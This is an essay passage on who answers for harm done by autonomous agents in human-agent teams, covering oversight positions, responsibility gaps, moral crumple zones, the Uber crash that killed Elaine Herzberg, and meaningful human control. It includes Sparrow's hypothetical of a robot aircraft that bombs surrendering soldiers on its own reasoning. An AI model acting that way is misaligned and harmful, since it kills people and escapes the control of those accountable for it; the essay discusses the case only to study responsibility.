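# Responsibility in human-agent teams: who answers for an autonomous agent, and how that affects the use of explanations

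## What it means to supervise an autonomous agent and to be responsible for it

Firefighters, drivers, drone operators, doctors and soldiers increasingly work with agents, which are software or robotic systems that choose and carry out actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. A human-agent team is a person and an agent who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The person is usually the supervisor, who monitors the agent as it works and can approve its actions, override them or take over. The maker designs, trains or sells the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and assigns the supervisor. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of these parties should answer for harm the team causes, and psychologists study whom people blame. Explainable AI, a neighbouring field, develops ways of giving supervisors information about why an agent acted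 as it did. The two subjects are connected because a supervisor who understands an agent may bear more responsibility for what it does, and expecting to answer for the agent may lead a supervisor to examine the explanation more closely.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone that flew its routes alone. Each participant watched video from the drone until something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound marked the handover of control. The video ran for ten more seconds and stopped. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. With a real drone, a supervisor could choose an emergency landing and the drone could come down on a cyclist.

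### From tool to teammate

On 13 May 2025 a Dutch fire brigade, Limburg-Noord, sent a robot into a burning shop where hazardous substances made the work too dangerous for people. The robot was a tool, because firefighters steered it by remote control. Verhagen (2026) uses the case in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* to show what would have to change for the robot to become a teammate. Steering gets harder in low visibility and adds to a heavy workload, so the brigade would like a more autonomous robot. That robot would put out fires and bring out victims in places nobody else can go. The firefighters would decide which victims to rescue and use the robot's sensor data to choose its next destination.

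The firefighter and the robot are a team because each can act independently but they also need each other. Verhagen distinguishes required interdependence, where one party lacks the skill or resources to do a job alone, from opportunistic interdependence, where each could do the job alone but they do it better together. In both cases, the firefighter must be able to observe, predict and direct the robot. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist Gary Klein's list of commitments for teamwork, which also includes agreeing to work together and maintaining common ground.

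A courier who flies a drone by joystick is using a tool. The supervisor of a self-flying drone is in a team with it, because the supervisor sees the street only through the drone's camera and the drone cannot get out of some emergencies without the supervisor. But calling the drone a teammate only describes how the work is divided and doesn't determine who is to blame if something goes wrong.

### Gate, switch or bystander

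The supervisor's position is usually called "human in the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase draws on aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, on autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions, and on machine learning, where human input helps to train the model. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to clarify the term by asking what would happen if the person did nothing.

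A person is in the loop, working as a gate, if the process cannot produce an output without them. They are on the loop, working as a switch, if the process would run to its end anyway but they could prevent, change or override the result. For example, a drone that hovers until its supervisor approves a landing site has a human in the loop, while a drone that will land in seven seconds unless the supervisor objects has a human on the loop. A well-known ten-level scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind between those two levels.

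A person can also be out of the loop while sitting at the controls. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct it. The same applies to a drone that swerves around a bird in a fraction of a second. Someone may have set the thresholds for the manoeuvre beforehand, but that gives them control over how the drone behaves in general, not over this particular swerve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a further position, "over the loop", for the person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

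People who must approve everything start to rubber-stamp when the volume rises, people who only monitor lose vigilance, and people who review aggregate results find out late about harm to individuals. Baum and Laux therefore define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in a way that substantially reduces the risk. Under this definition, merely having to click a button doesn't make someone an overseer.

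In real jobs, one person can hold more than one of these positions. A radiologist who works with a diagnostic system can override one of its outputs and also report a pattern of errors to others, which makes the radiologist both user and overseer, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The drone supervisor changes position mid-flight, because the drone depends on the supervisor only after the handover. Baum and Laux warn that a person who is busy running a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it.

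### Short deadlines, rare failures and strangers

These positions exist in office software too, where a bad approval often wastes an afternoon. Safety work is harder on the supervisor, most obviously because there is less time. The drone supervisor has seventeen seconds from the alarm to the deadline, which is longer than some military cases allow. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, mentions automated anti-missile systems, which armed forces use because human decisions may come too late. He doubts it makes sense to speak of a human on the loop when the human cannot intervene in time.

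Failures are also rare, so the supervisor spends most of the shift watching a drone that needs no help. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", Baum and Laux argue that automation often leaves the human with a more demanding task while taking away the practice and engagement that would make it manageable. Kong and colleagues list the usual results, including complacency, over-trust and loss of situation awareness (an understanding of what is happening and what will happen next).

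Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, belongs with these. Noorman gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). In 1988 the American missile cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two warships nearby had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because they thought its crew had information from Aegis that they lacked. Noorman extends the term to cover the opposite error, ignoring automated warnings. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, had seen so many cryptic and mostly harmless error messages that she tended to ignore them,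 and she missed the one that mattered. A drone supervisor could make either mistake when responding to on-screen alarms.

Autonomous agents also affect people outside the team, such as the cyclist, who did not choose the drone, could not see the screen and had no say in the supervisor's training. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists those who might be responsible: the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state as regulator. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to pick out the one who should answer for it.

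### Seven senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty lies in the word, which covers several relations between a person and an outcome.

A party's causal responsibility is how much its actions contributed to what happened. The supervisor who pressed the landing command contributed to the cyclist's injury, and so perhaps did the maker's programmers and whoever last serviced the camera. Causal responsibility does not imply blame. For example, a person may be blameless if they flip a switch and cause an explosion that they had no reason to expect, a case Talbert describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

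Role responsibility consists of the duties attached to a position. The drone supervisor's duties are to watch, to respond to the alarm and to step in. A supervisor can neglect these duties without causing harm. If the supervisor has dozed off when the drone's motors fail, and no command could have saved it, the supervisor has failed in the role but contributed nothing to the crash. A supervisor can also do the job properly and still cause an injury, for example by following every procedure and landing the drone on a street that the map wrongly marks as closed.

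A person is morally responsible for something if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, and the supervisor with the faulty map probably is not. Liability is legal responsibility, such as a duty to pay damages or exposure to punishment. Either can exist without the other. A deployer may owe the cyclist compensation even though nobody on its staff behaved badly, while a supervisor who did not care where the drone landed may owe nothing because it happened to hit nobody.

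Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishes three further senses of responsibility. Accountability concerns who is to blame, answerability concerns who is in a position to justify the conduct, and attributability concerns whose decision it was. He takes the scheme from the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker.

Scholars of public administration give accountability a more institutional meaning, which suits a workplace better. In their sense, an actor is accountable if it is expected to justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can impose consequences. A drone supervisor is accountable in this way if a review board can demand a justification and suspend them. The supervisor's manager is also accountable, and may take the blame for a landing that somebody else chose.

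Someone is answerable if they can properly be asked for reasons, even if they have none to give. If the software greyed out five of the six actions without giving grounds, the board can reasonably question the supervisor and still get no useful answer. Zeiser ties answerability to the ability to explain and justify, so he would say that this supervisor falls short of it. He adds that the supervisor may still deserve blame if relying on an opaque system was negligent.

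Attributability, the least familiar of the seven, applies when an act expresses a person's own judgment about what matters. Zeiser's example is a recruiter, Susan, who uses software to rank applicants without knowing how it weighs experience against a commitment to diversity. She makes the final choice, but the values behind it are only partly hers. Suppose the drone's software likewise ranks landing sites by weighing the risk to pedestrians against the price of the aircraft, and the supervisor picks the top one without knowing about this trade-off. The supervisor caused the landing, held the role and may have to answer to the board, but did not make the judgment that avoiding damage to the drone is worth a small risk to a cyclist.

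Philosophers disagree about whether all these senses of responsibility are needed. Angela Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Attributionists think that blaming someone for an act is justified if the act is attributable to them, while Watson thinks blame raises an extra question of fairness. They would disagree, for example, about whether to blame a supervisor hardened by years of false alarms.

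### Control and knowledge

Whether a person deserves blame for an action usually depends on two conditions: they had adequate control over it, and their state of knowledge makes it proper to hold them accountable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the usual view, on which each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient. Coeckelbergh traces both to Aristotle, who required that an action originate in the agent and that the agent not act in ignorance.

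For the drone supervisor, control means having a live option that would make a difference and the time to take it. Faas and colleagues' simulation contains a neat case of its absence. In the last of the ten emergencies every available action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Whatever the participants chose, they helped to bring about a crash that they could not have avoided. (Participants whom the software restricted to a single action also felt less responsible for it.)

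A supervisor might still deserve blame when no available option would prevent a crash. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides on an action by himself, unaware that another man, Black, would have made him do it if he had wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from such cases that responsibility depends on whether the process behind the action responds to reasons, not on whether the person had an alternative. On that view, a supervisor who has six options that all end in a crash and picks the one nearest a playground out of indifference can still be blamed for the choice, though it is harder to blame them for the crash itself.

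To meet the knowledge condition, the supervisor must see the alarm and have some grasp of why the drone is in trouble and what each action would do to it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it is the supervisor's own fault, as with skipped training, and a stronger one when the maker's interface hid the relevant fact. If nobody in the chain meets both the knowledge and control conditions, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. A supervisor who takes the blame despite having had little control is called a moral crumple zone.

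### Why not blame the drone?

Noorman reports that most philosophers agree that current computer systems are not moral agents, meaning agents that can be held morally responsible. Coeckelbergh assumes this without arguing for it, but gives the standard grounds. An artificial agent has neither freedom nor consciousness, so it makes no sense to demand that it act voluntarily or know what it is doing. Others point out that a machine cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, extends the case to large language models, the text-generating systems behind many present agents. Such a model can produce different answers to the same question because software draws each word partly at random. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, and that the model is not committed to its outputs or guided by reasons in producing them.

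Some philosophers disagree. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer could be morally responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, which computers lacked at the time. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed treating artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, much as an owner corrects a dog without thinking it wicked. Deborah Johnson objects to treating machines as moral agents at all, because doing so draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

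More recent dissenters dispute the standard grounds. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action and has causal control over what it does, and that neither machines nor people need any mysterious extra ingredient. He leaves open whether any current system qualifies, though he notes that Frank Martela credits agents built on language models with "functional free will". Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could act for moral reasons, understand them and be responsible without having any experiences.

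These arguments weaken the claim that no machine could ever be responsible, but they give much less support for holding the drone responsible. Semler's moral agent is a thought experiment, and free will is often taken as a precondition of moral responsibility, so even a system that passed List's test would still have to meet that condition. With present agents, the search for someone to blame still leads back to the supervisor, the deployer and the maker.

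### What an explanation can contain

Of the two conditions, knowledge is the one that an explanation can most directly improve. Verhagen distinguishes it from transparency. A transparent drone discloses information, such as its battery level and the wind speed. An explanation clarifies that information, for instance by connecting it to the landing site the drone proposes. Four kinds matter most for a supervisor:

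- **Which features weighed most.** The drone proposes the riverbank mainly because of the low battery and the crosswind. Verhagen considers such explanations useful for predicting an agent and for spotting biases in it.
- **What would have changed the decision.** The drone would have proposed the car park if it had been empty. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one choice over another, do similar work.
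- **What consequences may follow.** Landing on the riverbank will probably destroy the parcel, and staying in the air risks a fall onto the road.
- **A record of the agent's steps.** A log shows what the sensors registered, which options the software removed and when the alarm sounded.

An agent can also report how confident it is, which helps a supervisor decide whether to trust it. How well any of this works is mostly unknown because, according to Verhagen, fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies empirically test how effective their explanations are for the people who receive them.

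A supervisor with seven seconds left might have time to read one line. The log is of little help then, but it becomes valuable afterwards, when a review board tries to establish who did what and when. Coeckelbergh points out that responsibility is hard to attribute without such a record. He also thinks that people who argue for explanations usually consider only the person at the controls. In his view, the people affected by a decision may also demand reasons for it, so the supervisor needs an explanation partly to be able to give one to the cyclist.

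## Responsibility gaps and blame that falls on the supervisor

When an agent injures someone, there may be nobody who deserves the blame, or the blame may fall on a supervisor who could have done little to prevent the injury. Philosophers have mostly worried about the first problem. Concern about the second comes largely from studies of accidents in power stations and cockpits.

### How a gap could arise

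In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with responsibility for ordinary machines. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A manual, whether written or implicit, tells the owner what the device will do, and an owner who uses it accordingly takes on both control and responsibility. Matthias thinks this arrangement doesn't work for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.

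Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard it was to cross and uses these memories to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes however good its programmer is.

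The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over an agent that learns and acts by itself.
3. The agent cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.

Matthias concentrates on the humans and doesn't discuss whether a machine could be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes up that question with a hypothetical case from war. A robot aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they are surrendering and has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

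Sparrow rules out each party that might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will in any case make choices they did not predict or encourage. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and no one can punish the aircraft itself.

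Often it doesn't matter that nobody is responsible. Matthias mentions a remote-controlled rover lost in a Martian sandstorm, when radio signals took twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. There is a responsibility gap only if somebody ought to be responsible. Sparrow argues that somebody ought to be responsible when people die in war. An army that accepts no responsibility for killing its enemies treats them like vermin, he says, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to adapt its morals and laws.

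### Where the argument is weak

Blame plausibly requires control and foresight, but this leaves open what a person must foresee. Someone who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose in a park cannot predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame when it bites one. Matthias dismisses a related reply in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this doesn't guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so the figure doesn't help in deciding who is responsible. He seems to dismiss the reply too quickly. A deployer who knows roughly how often the drone's emergency landings go wrong can foresee that someone will get hurt, though not which cyclist, and can keep the drone away from cycle paths.

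Matthias's own account shows that learning agents escape control only to a degree. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. Someone who trains a neural network can find out what it does only by testing it, and if the network keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date. The maker can recover some control by stopping the agent's learning before release and testing that version. Sparrow writes that "at some point" a weapon becomes too autonomous for its programmers or commander to be responsible, but he does not say where that point lies. He compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The argument therefore shows that responsibility weakens as autonomy grows, but not that any particular agent has become so autonomous that no one is responsible for what it does.

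Matthias and Sparrow both doubt that a human supervisor solves the problem. Matthias points to machines that act too fast for anyone to step in and machines that have more information than their supervisors. Sparrow adds that even a pilot who makes the final decision to fire may be relying on software that has marked an object on the screen as hostile. The pilot then has control but lacks knowledge, like a drone supervisor who trusts a faulty map.

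Sparrow's case against holding the machine responsible rests on punishment. An army could lock a robot up, damage it or dock its wages, but he thinks none of this would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A robot that suffered that way would be a moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to die in place of a soldier. The argument works well against present machines but is less secure as a claim about all possible machines, since Semler thinks an entity without any experiences could still be responsible.

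Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers to show that something can act by itself without being responsible for what it does. Child soldiers choose what to do on the battlefield, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children are too young to answer for their actions. The comparison may weaken his case, since most people would severely blame a commander for giving a child a rifle, precisely because the child cannot answer for what follows.

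### Can someone else take the responsibility?

The example of child soldiers suggests the most natural reply, that whoever decided to deploy the agent is responsible for what it does. Sparrow says armed forces favour this answer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land off target and is responsible if they do. Sparrow replies that autonomous weapons are supposed to differ from shells because they choose their own targets, and that it becomes less fair to hold the officer responsible for a choice the more it is really the weapon's own.

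But a critic can grant this and instead blame the officer for deploying a weapon that was known to make bad choices. This reply accounts for reckless deployment. If the officer had good evidence that the weapon was safe, however, the decision to deploy it was reasonable and the officer is not to blame for it, so the responsibility gap remains in these cases.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. Without the requirement of high standing, a delivery company could make every new drone supervisor sign such a promise, and the least powerful person involved would carry the responsibility. A general who signs has to answer for a bombing, and perhaps resign over it, but does not become guilty of a wrong by signing.

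A more familiar legal device is strict liability, which can make a party pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. The injured cyclist gets compensation, and the deployer has a reason to buy safer drones. But liability does not imply blame, so strict liability does not settle who is to blame.

Others deny that the gap does much harm. Simpson and Müller (2016) point out that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was culpable, and that people accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept robots in the same way if they reduce the overall risk, keep the risk to each person involved as low as possible and fail as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what counts as reasonable care. Engineers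 know the answer for a bridge, but nobody has settled it for an agent whose behaviour emerges from data and from the actions of many companies. The objection is strong for a new kind of agent and should get weaker as accident records accumulate.

A few recent papers suggest that the responsibility gap is an old problem with a new name. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that it reduces to either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) attributes the gap to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. If they are right, drone companies can learn from how societies deal with large bureaucracies, which also do harm that no single member chose.

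### Several gaps with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that learning machines did not create the problem, but they think the term "responsibility gap" conflates at least four things.

| Gap | What is missing | Example with a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it would be fair to blame | A rare mix of wind, map data and software brings the drone down on a cyclist, and nobody could have predicted it |
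| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to other people | The supervisor cannot tell the cyclist why the drone chose that street |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to a court, a parliament or citizens | A police force flies the drone, but a private supplier keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The engineers think only about delivery times |

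Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's moral accountability is close to answerability, and their active responsibility is a forward-looking duty much like role responsibility. These distinctions matter because the gaps need different remedies. A good explanation of the drone's choice would help the supervisor answer to the cyclist, but it wouldn't make the engineers care about pedestrians, and it would help the public only if the supplier had to disclose it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust purely technical or legal fixes and recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control.

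Zeiser describes another gap, in attributability, which can arise even when nothing goes wrong. An example is the supervisor who picks the drone's top-ranked landing site without knowing about its hidden trade-off. Zeiser thinks the gap would remain even if the supervisor happened to share the software's values, because the supervisor must also know what they are. He suggests showing users the values so they can endorse them, or letting users adjust them. A tool could also supply only facts and leave value judgments to the user, but he warns that factual information can contain hidden value judgments too.

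### Too many responsible parties

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm by AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few, as is usually claimed. He starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful and does not deserve blame, but if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. Kiener concludes that the driver is "strictly" answerable, meaning answerable without having been at fault. It is enough that he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

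The driver may owe the parents only a short answer, perhaps that he did his best and could not have prevented what happened. If he shows that he took care, he has answered them and may escape blame, whereas under strict liability evidence of care makes no difference.

When software replaces the driver, engineers have written it, testers have checked it, regulators have approved it, designers have made the display, and a user is supposed to stay alert. In Kiener's example, Carol's software speeds the vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener holds that both people must answer for the whole crash. In his view, each person's responsibility does not shrink when more people are involved, although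 a larger causal contribution may create a stronger obligation to answer. He excludes people whose mistakes never took effect, such as the designer of a faulty backup system if the vehicle crashed before the backup came into play.

When many people are responsible, it isn't practical to make them all answer, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. Kiener had already asked in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether a person could take on responsibility just by declaring it. The strongest objection was that words cannot create responsibility where there was none. This objection doesn't apply if many people are answerable from the start, because a volunteer then only has to give the others permission to single him or her out.

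Matthias could fairly reply that Kiener has changed the subject, since many people may owe explanations without any of them deserving blame. Kiener accepts that possibility and asks why blame would still be needed once everybody answers properly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's discussion of culpability suggests that people who can reliably avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. This matters less if having to explain themselves is unpleasant enough to have the same effect. Kiener has still shown that "nobody is responsible" is usually false if it means that nobody has to answer. But when many people should answer, the person who was at the controls is the easiest to call on.

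### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility when a machine fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The public blames the operator rather than the designers and managers. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. A *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed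 Primarily on Human Error".

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. The official French report listed equipment, training and crew responses among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

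Elish traces part of this pattern to rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however little of the flying the pilot does. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

Her evidence consists of a few famous accidents and the American press coverage of them, so it shows that crumple zones occur but not how often. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25 overdoses, after which newspapers blamed the computer and patients' lawyers targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests this happened because the news broke almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software fault, and because the operator could not have seen that the machine was malfunctioning.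 If she is right, operators are most likely to be blamed just after a public disaster in which they had some warning and reacted badly, as in many emergency handovers. Experiments on how observers blame drivers and their cars test the pattern more systematically.

### Deserving blame and receiving it

Matthias's fear that there will be nobody to blame is compatible with Elish's account of people being blamed, because he is concerned with who deserves blame and she with who receives it. After an accident, the supervisor can be blamed even if nobody deserves it. Elish writes that operators may "absorb" responsibility when gaps in accountability arise. Matthias wants to address the gap partly to avoid the injustice of blaming people for machines they could not control, and Sparrow fears the same injustice for his officer.

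A crumple zone can also form where there is no responsibility gap. At Three Mile Island, the managers who ignored the maintenance problem were plausible targets for blame, but the attention on the operators helped to hide them. Someone who believes that an accident falls into a gap may stop looking for culprits, which benefits a careless deployer. Suspecting a crumple zone is a reason to look beyond the operator to the people who designed the job, and it seems sensible to investigate them before concluding that nobody was at fault.

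### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour when it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At that speed, it had about 110 metres left. The system tracked her the whole time but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that the system first classified her as a vehicle and then reclassified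 her several times, and quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it could not avoid the crash, and Uber had designed it to rely on the driver in that situation rather than brake hard. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving.

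The driver was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been watching the driving system's display and had not been using either of her phones. The NTSB rejected this account in its final report and found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

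The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard, and it ruled out the driver's inexperience, fatigue and intoxication. But it also called the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to keep them attentive, and attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had moved from two people in each test car to one. Other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

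The criminal case focused much more narrowly on the driver. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the driver. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

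This case shows little sign of the gap that Matthias describes, in which a machine learns dangerous behavior that its makers could not have foreseen. The car's designers had not accounted for people who cross away from crosswalks, which drivers know to expect. Uber put a person in the seat because it expected the experimental system to fail sometimes. It later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. So the company had enough control and foresight to be fairly blamed. It is harder to say which of its employees should be blamed, because many people contribute to a poor safety culture. If this case has a culpability gap, it is this old problem of many hands.

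The driver fits Elish's description only in part. She could have braked at any moment, knew that this was her job and chose to look at a phone, so she deserves some blame and had a much weaker excuse than the pilots of Flight 447. But she had no control over the software's failure to account for jaywalkers, the disabled automatic emergency braking or the decision to leave one person alone with a monitoring task that people are known to do badly. She was a crumple zone because she alone bore the criminal consequences of a failure that the company had contributed to heavily. Kiener would add that the engineers, managers and state officials all owed Herzberg's family an answer, whether or not they deserved punishment.

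Uber had to explain its actions to the NTSB, which gave the fullest public account of the company's part in the death. But the board does not assign fault and could not hold anyone liable, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

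## Meaningful human control and the division of decisions between person and agent

The NTSB could establish who had contributed to Herzberg's death only after the crash. Some philosophers want to arrange responsibility beforehand, by designing an agent and the work around it so that someone can always properly answer for what the agent does. They call this meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control, although nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

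Like Baum and Laux, they argue that having a person in the loop who merely presses a button is not enough. They also disagree with opponents of autonomous weapons who think a human must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. In their view, a person can control an agent from far away and long in advance, but the arrangement must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

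Both conditions adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the process behind his inaction does not respond to reasons. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an agent as part of the process through which people act, and ask the same of it:

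- **Tracking.** The agent's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the behaviour would change to match.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the agent is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person can also understand that others may fairly blame them for those effects.

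Tracking depends on how a system would behave in other circumstances, so a good record does not prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A delivery drone could avoid cyclists on every test flight because it had learned to avoid painted cycle lanes, and then land on a cyclist in a street without painted lanes.

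The reasons an agent tracks need not be its supervisor's. A self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even if the person in it interprets them differently. Tracking human reasons also does not make an agent good, since the reasons may be bad. Suppose a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon is under meaningful human control because it serves the commander's reasons, and the commander is clearly culpable.

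Tracing is the idea that responsibility can lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having started to drink. With agents, responsibility can also lead back to another person. A pilot should check before a flight whether the collision-avoidance system will allow a proper response in an emergency. If the pilot could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may lead back to the engineers, who therefore have a duty to build systems that users can check.

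Tracing requires one person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. This leaves a responsibility gap, since nobody has both kinds of understanding. The Uber crash may have had a similar cause, as Uber relied on the driver to act in emergencies and she may have come to rely on the car.

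The remedies go beyond the agent's software. A city could give automated vehicles separate lanes to keep them away from cyclists, and a deployer could train and license its supervisors. Much of Matthias's argument still holds on this view. If nobody can understand a learning agent well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, the agent is outside meaningful human control, and the sensible conclusion is not to deploy it in that setting.

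### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

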